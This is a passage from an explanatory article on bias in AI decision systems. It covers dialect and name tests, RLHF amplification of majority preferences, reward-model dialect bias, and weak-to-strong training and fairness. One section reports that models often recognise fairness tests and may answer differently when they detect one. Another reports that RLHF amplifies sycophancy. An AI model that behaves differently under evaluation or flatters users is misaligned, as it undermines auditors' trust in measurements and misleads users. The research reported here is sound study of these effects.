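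Agarwal's team also compared the reasons models gave when they denied both versions of an application. The models usually listed more reasons for the minority-area version, even Mistral-7B, whose denial rates for the two versions were almost equal. An applicant given more reasons has more to fix before reapplying, and an audit of approval rates alone would miss this difference.

### Defendants judged by their dialect

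The best-known paired test in criminal justice signaled race only through language. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compared tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, with tweets in standard American English. Many were pairs with the same meaning, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, including GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

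The preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) reports tests of language models in a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The models gave conviction a higher probability than acquittal 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% of the time when it was in standard English. For defendants who had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over life in prison 27.7% of the time with African American English texts and 22.8% of the time with standard English texts.

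When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 associated them most strongly with positive words such as "brilliant" and "intelligent". Its associations with text in African American English included "suspicious" and "aggressive". A test that stated the defendant's race could have missed this prejudice. Larger models showed less bias when the prompt mentioned race but more in response to dialect.

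A tweet about a bad dream has no bearing on guilt, but the experiment gave the models no option to answer that it was irrelevant. The results are good evidence of what these models associated with the dialect, but they are a poor guide to how the models would judge a defendant whose file contained witness statements and physical evidence.

The dialect effect has persisted in newer models. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the same short texts in both dialects. The table shows the average difference in how often the models answered yes.

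| Question about the text or its writer | African American English minus standard English | Models with a gap in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional in tone? | −77 points | 19 of 19 |
| Educated? | −69 points | 19 of 19 |
| Worth hiring? | −31 points | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent? | −18 points | 16 of 19 |
| Angry? | +15 points | 19 of 19 |

The gap in professional tone is the least surprising, since many people would also call a text in dialect informal. The answers about hiring and intelligence are more worrying because they are judgments about the writer. Törnberg did not ask about guilt or sentencing, so Hofmann's courtroom figures should be read as describing earlier models, not current ones.

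The hiring result reversed when the test used names instead of dialect. All 19 models rated people with Black names as more worth hiring than people with White names, by 3 points on average, and did the same for Arab names by 8 points. In other recent tests, Morla and colleagues found a small effect in which White men's names scored lowest, and Vohra and Ravikiran found a slight advantage for Black names that was no longer statistically significant after correction. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models to do well on the name test, which is famous and easy to run, but have done little to change how models respond to dialect. The same models still rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined, so the effect of that training seems to be narrow.

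### When a difference is justified

US law forbids lenders from using race at all, so any difference by race is a fault. Medicine is harder to judge because some differences in treatment are justified. A doctor should consider pregnancy when a young woman has abdominal pain, and may reasonably keep a homeless patient who has nowhere to recover in the hospital longer. Neither reason would justify giving richer patients more scans for the same symptoms.

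A paired test shows that two answers differ, but not which one is right. If a model recommends a scan for a rich patient and none for a poor one, it may be recommending an unnecessary scan or omitting a needed one. Determining which requires a clinical standard. UCSF reports that the differences in Omar's study did not match what doctors would recommend, which supports calling them bias.

A system can be unfair even when a paired test of identity finds no difference. The hospital risk score did not use race as an input, so changing a patient's race would have left its biased scores unchanged. A language model could also treat identical medical records identically and still underestimate illness in patients whose doctors had recorded less of it. Paired tests cannot detect this bias because they hold the biased records constant.

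### Test prompts and real use

Most of these experiments used short prompts and asked for a one-line answer. Bowen and colleagues do not expect lenders to use an off-the-shelf model for underwriting in this way. A real system would probably include longer instructions, full documents and a human reviewer, any of which could reduce the bias or add to it.

The set-up can affect a model's answers far more than the patient's identity does. In Young and Matthews's tests, the same White male reference patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers, depending on the model and its settings. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank candidates, being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places, at least as much as any name did. A hospital or lender therefore has to test the exact system it plans to use.

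Published rankings are not a reliable guide to which models are most biased. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compared ten testing tools on ten leading models. The tools could detect bias but generally disagreed about which models had the most. Two gave opposite results on age, with one finding that models favored younger job candidates and the other that they leaned against the stereotype.

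Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had received earlier and asked what the request was for. When the candidates differed only by name, the models labeled the request a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also gave this label when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, and they ranked the candidates as equal in both cases. The models may have avoided choosing because they recognized a test, or they may have found no reason to prefer one candidate.

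To separate these explanations, the researchers disguised the test by mixing names across applications of different quality. Only 2% of the models' answers then described it as a fairness test. Any hidden preference should have appeared here, but none did in hiring, where a large follow-up ruled out a penalty of more than about 0.05 places in the ranking. For lending and triage, the tests could rule out only penalties larger than 0.13 and 0.23 places. An earlier study of charitable aid found much larger gaps in disguised tests, so this result may not hold for every kind of decision.

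### Groups of model agents

Some systems divide a decision among several agents, which are copies of a language model with different roles. *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such a group amplifies or suppresses its members' bias. The study uses data on students' grades, not on patients, borrowers or defendants. The agents had to predict whether each student would pass or fail, and the researchers planted the bias by secretly telling agents to favor female or male students in borderline cases.

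In the most elaborate setup, one agent explained patterns in the data, another made a prediction, and a conventional statistical model made its own. If the two predictions disagreed, a third agent decided. The table shows by how many percentage points the instruction to favor female students in mathematics shifted the gap in predicted failure rates.

| Model | One biased agent working alone | Group: effects of biasing each agent separately, added up | Group: all three agents biased |
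|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 | 39 | 19 | 37 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 7 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 | 18 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 29 | 13 | 8 |
| Qwen3.6+ | 30 | 19 | 14 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that groups amplify bias beyond the sum of its parts. In this table, the combined effect was larger than the sum only for Gemini-3 and GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.4's difference is within the margin of error. For the other three models, it was smaller. In four of the five models, a group made entirely of biased agents was less biased than one biased agent working alone.

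The statistical model probably explains much of this suppression, since no one had told it to favor anyone and its prediction stood whenever the agents agreed with it. When only the predicting agent was biased, adding the statistical model and the deciding agent cut the effect by 74% on average. The protection weakened when the deciding agent was also biased, because that agent settled disagreements.

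## Language models trained on human preferences

A language model that has only learned to predict text can respond to a question in many styles, some of them rude or useless. Developers usually train it further on people's judgments of its answers, most often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). These judgments are opinions, so the model can learn a bias that the raters share, and the training can also amplify that bias.

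### How preference tuning works

Developers first train the model on examples of good answers, which gives them a starting model. This model then writes pairs of answers to many prompts, and a person picks the better answer in each pair. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score $r$ that predicts these choices. The standard assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that

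$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}.$$

Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. A model trained only to raise its score can drift into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate, so they add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The tuned model $\pi$ should maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}}),$$

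where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the probabilities of its answers have moved and $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull back towards the start. A cheaper method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

### How a 60% preference can become 98%

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. The odds are 1.5 to 1, so the Bradley–Terry model gives a reward difference of $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. The best solution to the training goal multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. The tuned model's odds are therefore

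$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(B)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\beta}\right)=\frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(B)}\times 1.5^{1/\beta}.$$

The table shows how often the tuned model gives answer A.

| | Starting model gives A 10% of the time | Starting model gives A 50% of the time | Starting model gives A 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
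| $\beta=1$ | 14% | 60% | 93% |
| $\beta=0.5$ | 20% | 69% | 95% |
| $\beta=0.1$ | 86% | 98% | 99.8% |

If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, a $\beta$ of 1 reproduces the raters' split. A $\beta$ of 0.1 makes the reward difference count ten times as much, so the model almost never gives B, the answer 40% of raters preferred. With no penalty, the model would always give the majority's answer, even if the majority were only 51%, much as the hospital's cut-off turned a modest difference in scores into an all-or-nothing outcome.

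This amplification can be useful. If A is the correct dose of a drug and 60% of raters recognize it, patients are better off with a model that gives it 98% of the time. Amplification is harmful when raters differ for good reasons or when the majority shares a prejudice. If 60% of raters prefer an answer that plays down a patient's pain, the model will learn to almost always play it down.

The derivation assumes that raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the reward model has learned the 60–40 split exactly. It also assumes that the language model can represent any set of probabilities and that training reaches the best solution. In practice, reward models often overfit their data, and developers may stop training early, which would leave the model below 98%. The effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards, so doubling both leaves the result unchanged.

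### Preference collapse and a proposed correction

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the tuned model practically ignores a minority preference. They show that a small $\beta$ can cause it, but they emphasize the starting model more. If that model almost never gives answer A, multiplying the odds of A by 1.5 barely helps, even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

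Xiao and colleagues looked for this in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, by generating two answers to each prompt and comparing their probabilities. The starting models usually put nearly all the probability on one answer, while the reward models' preferences were more evenly spread. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since an answer's probability is the product of its words' probabilities and shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer.

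The experiment is weak evidence about opinions because it compares two exact wordings. A model could strongly favor one sentence over another and still express both points of view equally often across all the ways of phrasing them.

Their correction replaces the pull towards the starting model with a term that rewards variety:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)-\log\pi(y)\big].$$

The best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{r}$, which reproduces the 60–40 split regardless of the starting model. But used alone, the new term made OPT-1.3B produce unnatural text, with a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under the standard method (lower perplexity generally indicates more fluent text). The researchers therefore applied the new term only to answers to which the starting model gave a high enough probability, and kept the old penalty for the rest.

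The revised method reduced the distance between the tuned model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B (29%) and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B (41%). This distance measures agreement with the reward model. No people judged the results, although the paper describes the reduction as better alignment with human preferences. For Llama-2-7B, the average answer grew from 108 to 254 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output became less varied by the paper's measure.

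The experiments do not test the jump from 60% to 98% either, because their target is the reward divided by $\beta$. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, a model that gave A 98% of the time would count as a perfect match.

### Reward models and dialect

If a reward model gives one group's language lower scores, tuning will push the language model away from that language. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They translated the prompts and answers into African American English using software rules that speakers of the dialect had checked. All 17 models then picked the better answer less often, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

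All 17 models also scored the translated answers lower than the standard English originals, even when the prompt was in dialect. But speakers had rated the naturalness of such translations at only 3 out of 5, so the models may have been penalizing awkward writing. On 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, six models scored standard English significantly higher, nine scored the dialect significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. These texts were mostly tweets with no prompt, whereas reward models normally score answers to prompts. The evidence that reward models judge dialect less accurately is therefore stronger than the evidence that they score it lower because it is dialect.

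Results for newer reward models are also mixed. Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave ten of them the same reasoning problems in standard English and African American English, always with the same correct answer. Eight had a significant preference, but the direction depended on the task. On average, the models favored standard English for problems about algorithms and African American English for logic and planning, and all the effects were small. Single words found only in the African American English texts scored higher than words found only in the standard ones, so the models were not simply penalizing dialect vocabulary.

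Scores can also differ by subject. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, gave eight reward models 2,000 abstracts of research papers from each of eight academic fields and found that every model's scores differed significantly between fields. They treat the fields as occupational groups, but the results provide little evidence about race or sex, and the abstracts may differ in more than who wrote them.

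### From the raters to the finished model

*BA-DPO* (2026) divides each rater's bias into a part that all raters share and an individual part. It proves that a model trained on their ratings can absorb the shared part, which depends only on the prompt and the answer, so the model cannot distinguish it from quality. The model cannot represent the individual part because it is not given the raters' identities. Hiring more raters from the same background would therefore average out personal quirks but leave a common prejudice in place, and the raters' close agreement could make the labels look especially reliable.

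*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) follows a bias further, from the raters through the reward model to the tuned model's behavior. Its subject is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. If the starting model shows some behavior in a share $p$ of its answers, light tuning changes that share by approximately

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\,\big(\bar r_{\text{with}}-\bar r_{\text{without}}\big),$$

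where the bracket is the gap in average reward between answers with and without the behavior. In the earlier example with $\beta=1$, this gives $0.25\times0.41$, or 10 percentage points, which matches the rise from 50% to 60%. In the paper's experiments, reward gaps were common and shifted the model's behavior in every configuration. The same mathematics would apply to a habit of giving one group worse answers, although the paper did not test that.

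Bias in a reward model can come from the raters, but also from the existing language model that developers usually build it from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that a reward model keeps some of that language model's values. The researchers confirmed this by training their own reward models on different base models while controlling for the preference data. Dialect differences also exist before any rater is involved. Elle found that nine base models all predicted African American English less accurately than standard English with the same meaning.

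A reward model can also exaggerate patterns in its training data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models on pairs of answers altered to isolate superficial features. The models' preferences conflicted with the human majority's in 39.4% of evaluations.

One proposed remedy is to add a fairness constraint when training the reward model. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, prove that under their assumptions, a language model tuned with such a reward model will be at least as fair as one tuned without the constraint, apart from a small error. They tested the method on questions that invite a stereotype but give too little information to answer. A bias score for the small model Gemma-2-2B fell from 14.7 to 6.8 with almost no loss of accuracy. In this test, the reward model chose among ready-made answers, so the result does not directly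 show how biased a tuned language model's own writing would be.

The constraint only requires the reward model to match the raters' choices equally well for every group. If the raters share a prejudice, a reward model could satisfy the constraint by reproducing that prejudice equally accurately for each group.

### Training on a model's own output

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters, which creates another feedback loop. Those models are also biased. Törnberg tested 19 models from nine organizations in the United States, Europe and China, and 18 of them more often labeled text in African American English as toxic.

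Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.5. Every round of tuning starts from an evenly split model. The first round uses human preference labels, and each later round uses labels from the model tuned in the round before. The share of A rises from 60% in the human labels to 69% after one round, then to 84% and 96%. If people supply half the labels in each later round, the share settles at 90%. If they supply nine in ten, it settles at about 71%, close to the 69% after one round. As in Taori and Hashimoto's result, fresh human labels limit the drift but do not remove it.

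If half the labels in each later round come from comparisons rebalanced to split 50–50, the share of A slowly falls back towards 50%. This stops the amplification but also erases the real 60–40 preference, and erasing that preference is desirable only if it was a prejudice.

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) found in an experiment on generated text that bias can grow in a related way. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. For five rounds, the model then wrote new biographies that became the next round's training data. In one version, the researchers kept training the same model. In the other, they returned to an earlier model each time and changed only the data. The new biographies either continued the opening words of real ones or imitated three examples.

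After each round, the model had to identify people's professions from real biographies. The gap score below reflects how much its accuracy differed between men and women in the same profession. General knowledge is the percentage of correct answers on a broad multiple-choice exam, where guessing would score about 25%.

| Training method | Gap after human data | Highest gap in later rounds | Gap after round 5 | General knowledge after round 5 |
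|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, continued openings | 13.2 | 20.4 | 19.4 | 32% |
| Same model, imitated examples | 13.2 | 18.8 | 13.5 | 25% |
| Earlier model, continued openings | 13.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 | 39% |
| Earlier model, imitated examples | 13.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 | 37% |

General knowledge was 42% after training on the human biographies. In the first round, the gap rose under all four methods while general knowledge barely changed, which supports the researchers' main claim that bias can grow before a model visibly deteriorates. But in the second row, the gap returned almost to its starting point as general knowledge fell to the level of guessing, so the model may have become less biased only by becoming worse at everything. The gap also moved by several points from one round to the next, which makes small differences between the methods hard to interpret.

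The gender gap grew even though the training set contained equal numbers of biographies from each profession. Proskurina and colleagues did not test balancing men and women within each profession. They cite earlier work in which keeping enough human data prevented or reduced the general decline in quality, but they did not test whether it also stops the gender gap from growing.

### Evidence from medicine, finance and law

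These studies offer little direct evidence about high-stakes decisions. The closest medical example is one prompt in the tests by Mire and colleagues, asking for help with blood test results. One reward model scored the answer recommending a health professional higher when the answers were in standard English, but scored the answer offering to interpret the results higher when the same answers were translated into dialect. A single example can't show how often this happens.

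Choi and colleagues also tested their fairness constraint on US census employment data, where it reduced the gap in positive predictions between groups from 3.7 percentage points to 0.7 without lowering accuracy. The task was ordinary prediction from records and involved no human preferences. None of these studies tuned a language model on preferences and then measured its decisions about treatment, loans or bail.

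Other researchers have found racial differences in language models' medical, lending and legal answers, but they tested finished models, so their results do not show which stage of training was responsible. To find out, researchers could give the same loan applications or patient files to an open model before and after preference tuning, and then repeat the tuning with different raters.

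## A stronger model trained on a weaker model's labels

A model can also learn from the output of a smaller, less capable model. This can be useful when correct labels are scarce. For example, a hospital might have records for 500,000 patients, but its specialists might only have time to diagnose 500 of them. The hospital could train a small model on the 500 correct diagnoses, have it label the other records, and train a larger model on those labels. The larger model (the student) is often more accurate than the smaller one (its teacher), an effect researchers call weak-to-strong generalization. Higher accuracy doesn't necessarily make the student fairer than its teacher.

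### How a student can outperform its teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the idea at OpenAI to study a future problem. People will have to train models that are better than they are at some tasks, and their own judgments will then be the weak labels. Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the people. They trained it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on the result. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do, which they called the ceiling. Their measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

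$$\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}.$$

If the teacher answers 60% of questions correctly, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was only as capable as GPT-2. When the task was to predict which ChatGPT answers people prefer, as reward models do in preference tuning, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

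Burns and colleagues suggest that a large model already has much of the ability a task requires, so the labels mainly have to indicate which task to do. But training also rewards the student for copying the teacher's mistakes. To discourage this, the researchers added a term that rewards the student for making confident predictions, even where they differ from the teacher's labels. This raised the recovered share on language tasks to nearly 80%.

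What happens to a bias depends on the pattern of the teacher's mistakes. Suppose groups A and B each contain 100 creditworthy applicants, and the student can see only which group an applicant belongs to. The teacher approves most of them and wrongly rejects the rest at random. The student learns how often the teacher approves applicants from each group, then gives everyone in a group the teacher's more common decision for that group.

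| Teacher approves in A | Teacher approves in B | Student approves in A | Student approves in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 80 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| 80 | 40 | 100 | 0 |

If the teacher approves most of group B, the student corrects every mistake and removes any gap between the groups. If the teacher approves only 40 of the 100, the student rejects them all, and the gap grows from 40 points to 100. Average accuracy may not reveal this. With 900 creditworthy applicants in group A and 100 in B, the student would judge 90% of them correctly and the teacher 76%, even though the student rejected everyone in B.

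A student model can learn its teacher's mistakes when they follow a visible pattern. If the teacher rejects every applicant with a part-time job, the student can learn that rule exactly, and it then reproduces any gap in approval rates that the rule creates between groups.

### An experiment on fairness

Pawelczyk and colleagues were the first to test whether fairness, robustness and privacy carry over from a weak teacher to a strong student. The figures below come from the first version of their paper, dated December 2024. They described the same pattern of results in the version published at the ACL conference in July 2026, with Lillian Sun as first author.

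The main teacher and the student were language models from Pythia, an openly available family. The teacher had 14 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the student had 410 million. The fairness experiment used the Adult dataset, 48,842 records from the 1994 US census, and the models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The teacher learned from recorded incomes, then labelled a separate set of people to train the student. The researchers measured unfairness by the demographic parity difference between men and women.

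To make a model fairer, they added a regularizer to its training objective. With $x_i$ a person's features, $y_i$ the label, $f_w(x_i)$ the model's output and $\ell$ the prediction error, training minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\ell\big(f_w(x_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\,(a_i-\bar a)\,f_w(x_i)\Big].$$

Here $a_i$ is 1 for one sex and 0 for the other, $\bar a$ is the average of $a_i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over everyone, the added term is $\lambda$ times the covariance between group membership and output, which is a rescaled version of the gap between the groups:

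$$\operatorname{Cov}(a,f)=\bar a\,(1-\bar a)\,\big(\text{average output for }a=1\;-\;\text{average output for }a=0\big).$$

With equal numbers of men and women, a 20-point gap in average output adds $0.05\lambda$ to the objective.

The penalty does not use the labels, so biased labels cannot distort it as they can distort a fairness constraint based on error rates. But it pushes the groups' outputs to be equal even if the groups really differ. It also acts on average scores, so a cut-off can still produce a gap in decisions. The formula as printed rewards a negative covariance, so a large enough $\lambda$ would reverse the gap instead of closing it. The developer has to choose $\lambda$ by trial and error.

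The student's objective replaces the true labels with the teacher's and can include the confidence term from Burns and colleagues. If $\hat f(x)$ is the student's own prediction turned into a definite yes or no, the prediction loss becomes

$$(1-\alpha)\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x),f_w(x)\big)+\alpha\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x),\hat f(x)\big),$$

where $f_\theta$ is the student, $f_w$ the teacher, and $\alpha$ the weight on the student's own view. The researchers kept $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.3 because higher values made the students worse.

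The experiments used three set-ups: no regularizer, a regularizer for the teacher only, and regularizers for both teacher and student. The table shows when the student was more trustworthy than its teacher.

| | No regularizer | Teacher only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | No | No | Yes |
| Robustness to a change of writing style | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robustness to deliberate attacks | Yes | No | Yes |
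| Privacy | No | No | No |

Without a regularizer, the gap between men and women was about the same in the student as in the teacher. The student therefore inherited the teacher's bias, even though the student had about 29 times as many parameters.

Regularizing only the teacher made both models fairer, but the student was no fairer than the teacher. When the researchers regularized both, the student was significantly fairer than the teacher, and adding the confidence term made the student fairer still. The largest improvement was 3 percentage points, which they describe as a 60% decrease in unfairness. Accuracy never fell by more than 1.5 points.

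The fairness pattern also appeared with a larger teacher of 70 million parameters, with students of 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and when the researchers compared true positive rates instead of overall predictions. This makes the evidence stronger than a result from a single pair of models. But even the largest of these students is small by current standards, and the experiment used one dataset and compared only men and women.

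The experiment does not show how much the teacher's fairness contributed to the best result, because no set-up applied the penalty only to the student. A student trained with the penalty on an ordinary teacher's labels might have done as well. If most of the improvement comes from the student's penalty, buying or building a fair teacher matters less to a hospital or lender than knowing each person's group membership when training the student.

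The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of wrong labels. The teacher was trained on recorded incomes, and the researchers measured both models' accuracy against recorded incomes. A cleaner test would introduce a known error into the teacher's training labels, as Ceccon and colleagues did with chest X-rays, and then measure how much of it passed to the student.

### Robustness and privacy

The robustness results show that a student can gain some properties that its training didn't target. In one test, the models classified sentences as positive or negative after a rewrite in a different style, such as Shakespearean English. When only the teacher was regularized, the teacher was right 72% of the time and the student 75%. The larger student model may have done better because it was pretrained on more varied text or learned more from its pretraining.

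Robustness to deliberate attacks was less dependable. Including altered sentences in the teacher's training raised its accuracy on such sentences from 71% to 78%, and an ordinary student could not match that. When both models received this training, the student overtook the teacher, except when the teacher was the larger model with 70 million parameters.

To test privacy, the researchers used 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron. They gave each model the beginning of an email from its training data and measured how much of the model's continuation matched the original. A high match rate means an attacker could extract private text the same way.

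| Text extracted | No regularizer | Teacher only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the teacher | 18% | 14% | 14% |
| From the student | 45% | 44% | 26% |

The privacy method limits how much any one email can change the model and adds random noise during training. Using it to train the teacher protects only the teacher's emails. The student trained on different emails, and larger models tend to memorize more. Using the method on the student as well cut the extracted share from 44% to 26%, still nearly twice the teacher's 14%.

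Part of this result follows from how the researchers measured privacy. They tested each model on its own training data, so the student's 26% and the teacher's 14% come from different people's emails. They did not test whether the teacher's emails could leak through the student. That would be the important question for a hospital that shared a small model with a partner to avoid sharing its records.

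### When the two datasets contain different shares of a minority

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the right answer in most cases but doesn't determine it. Cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts, so a model may learn to rely on the background and misjudge a cow on sand. The cases that break the pattern form the minority group. A hospital may train a teacher model on one set of patients and use it to label another. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) analyzes what happens when the minority group's share differs between the two sets.

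In their model, the teacher mixes up the features that matter with the features that indicate the group, and the student separates them better. Let $m_T$, $m_S$ and $m_{\text{test}}$ be the minority's share of the teacher's data, the student's data and the test data. The result is simplest when the teacher and student represent the group in unrelated ways and the student has plenty of examples. The student's improvement in squared error is then proportional to

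$$k+D\,\big[(m_{\text{test}}-m_T)^2-(m_S-m_T)^2\big],$$

where $k$ is the number of group-related features that the teacher uses and $D$ measures how far apart the groups are on those features. The improvement shrinks with the squared difference between the minority shares in the two training sets, and it can become negative.

The table applies their formulas to a test population that is half minority, with $k=1$ and $D=20$. The errors are in arbitrary units.

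| Minority share, teacher's data | Minority share, student's data | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 10% | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 10% | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 50% | 5.2 | 4.2 |

As expected, a student trained on too few minority cases can do worse than its teacher. More surprisingly, the last two rows show that when the teacher was trained on few minority cases, a student trained on balanced data does much worse than one trained on data as unbalanced as the teacher's.

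This happens because a fitted line is most accurate near the average of the data used to fit it. In this simple case, the student lacks the group features that the teacher uses, so it learns the teacher's labels averaged over its own dataset. That average falls where the teacher's labels are most reliable if both datasets have the same mix of groups, but a different mix moves it to where they are less reliable.

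The theory also gives separate errors for the two groups. With the same numbers and 10% minority cases in both training sets, the teacher's error is 2.2 on the majority and 18.2 on the minority, while the student's is 1.0 on both. Weak-to-strong training can therefore remove a large gap in accuracy, but the student keeps part of the gap if it and the teacher represent the group in similar ways.

The theory behind this encouraging result assumes that the teacher's own training labels contain only random errors, unrelated to the group, a condition that hospitals and lenders often cannot meet. In this theory, the teacher is bad at minority cases because it has seen too few of them, and with enough data it would get them right. If records systematically miss illness in one group, the theory does not predict that a student would correct the error.

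Liu and colleagues tested their predictions on four image datasets. They used five existing vision models as teachers and students and trained only the final layer. In one dataset, the task was to identify birds whose usual background had changed, and another linked people's age with their gender. The minority made up between 0% and 5% of the original training sets.

When the teacher was trained on balanced data, students improved as their own data became more balanced. But when the teacher was trained on the original, unbalanced data, students gained most over their teachers when their own data were equally unbalanced, and the gain shrank as the minority share rose towards 50%. This held for both average accuracy and accuracy on the worst-served group. The pattern matches the theory, although the theory covers predicting a number and the experiments involved choosing a category.

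They also propose a remedy that does not require knowing anyone's group. After ordinary training, the developer keeps only the examples on which the student is most confident and retrains it on them. The retraining uses a loss that punishes disagreement with the teacher less severely:

$$\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's label and $q$ is between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes the usual loss, which grows without limit when the student considers the teacher's label almost impossible. With a larger $q$, a few wrong labels can do less damage.

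Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons. In relative terms, accuracy on the worst-served group rose by 21% on the bird images, 8% on the images of cats and dogs, and 4% on the faces.

The remedy, retraining the student on the examples it is confident about, would need careful testing before anyone used it on patients. When the student's data were balanced and the teacher's were not, this selection removed a disproportionate number of minority cases, which helped because the teacher had labelled those cases badly. But a student can also be confident about its teacher's consistent mistakes, so if the teacher reliably underestimated illness in one group, retraining could strengthen the bias.

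### Labels written by rules

Developers automated labeling before they had language models. In a method called weak supervision, they write several rough rules, such as "approve if the credit score is above 700", and combine the rules' answers into one label for each case. Software estimates how reliable each rule is from how often it agrees with the others, so nobody has to supply correct labels.

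Shin, Cromp and colleagues proved in *Mitigating Source Bias for Fairer Weak Supervision* (2023) that labels produced by rules can be arbitrarily unfair even if a model trained on the true labels would be perfectly fair. They assume that each rule is most accurate for a certain type of person and less accurate for people further from that type. As one group moves further away, the rule's accuracy for that group falls towards 50%, the level of guessing, while its accuracy for the other group stays the same.

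The researchers' example is a rule based on credit scores. Immigrants have had less time to build a credit history, so a threshold that works well for other applicants may be a poor way to judge them. The proof covers only the worst case, but they found the same pattern in the Adult census data. One of their rules was 90% to 100% accurate for one group and only 60% to 70% accurate for the other.

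To correct this, they estimate each rule's accuracy separately for each group. If a rule works much better for one group, they match every person in the other group to a similar person in the better-served group and use the rule's answer for that match. An immigrant with a short credit history might then receive the label the rule gives a long-established resident in a similar position.

The table shows the demographic parity difference and accuracy of models trained on each set of labels. The corrected rows use the simplest version, which matches people directly.

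| Dataset and labels | Gap between groups | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, true labels | 21.6 points | 82% |
| Adult, rule-based labels | 47.5 points | 72% |
| Adult, corrected labels | 43.9 points | 72% |
| Bank marketing, true labels | 12.8 points | 91% |
| Bank marketing, rule-based labels | 54.3 points | 67% |
| Bank marketing, corrected labels | 10.6 points | 88% |

Automatic labelling more than doubled the gap on the Adult data and quadrupled it on the bank data. The correction worked very well on the bank data but barely helped on the Adult data, where another version of it widened the gap to 89 points. Adding a conventional fairness method brought the gap on the Adult data close to zero.

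Pawelczyk and colleagues found no such amplification on the Adult data, probably because their teacher had learned from recorded incomes instead of handwritten rules. Judging from their figures, the starting gap also appears to have been only about 5 points, and a teacher with a small gap has little bias to pass on. The two teams' gaps are not directly comparable, though, because they used different models and versions of the dataset.

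Shin and colleagues estimate how accurate rules are from how often they agree, so if every rule makes the same mistake, the rules will look reliable. Human raters who share a prejudice can look reliable for the same reason.

### Which mistakes a student absorbs

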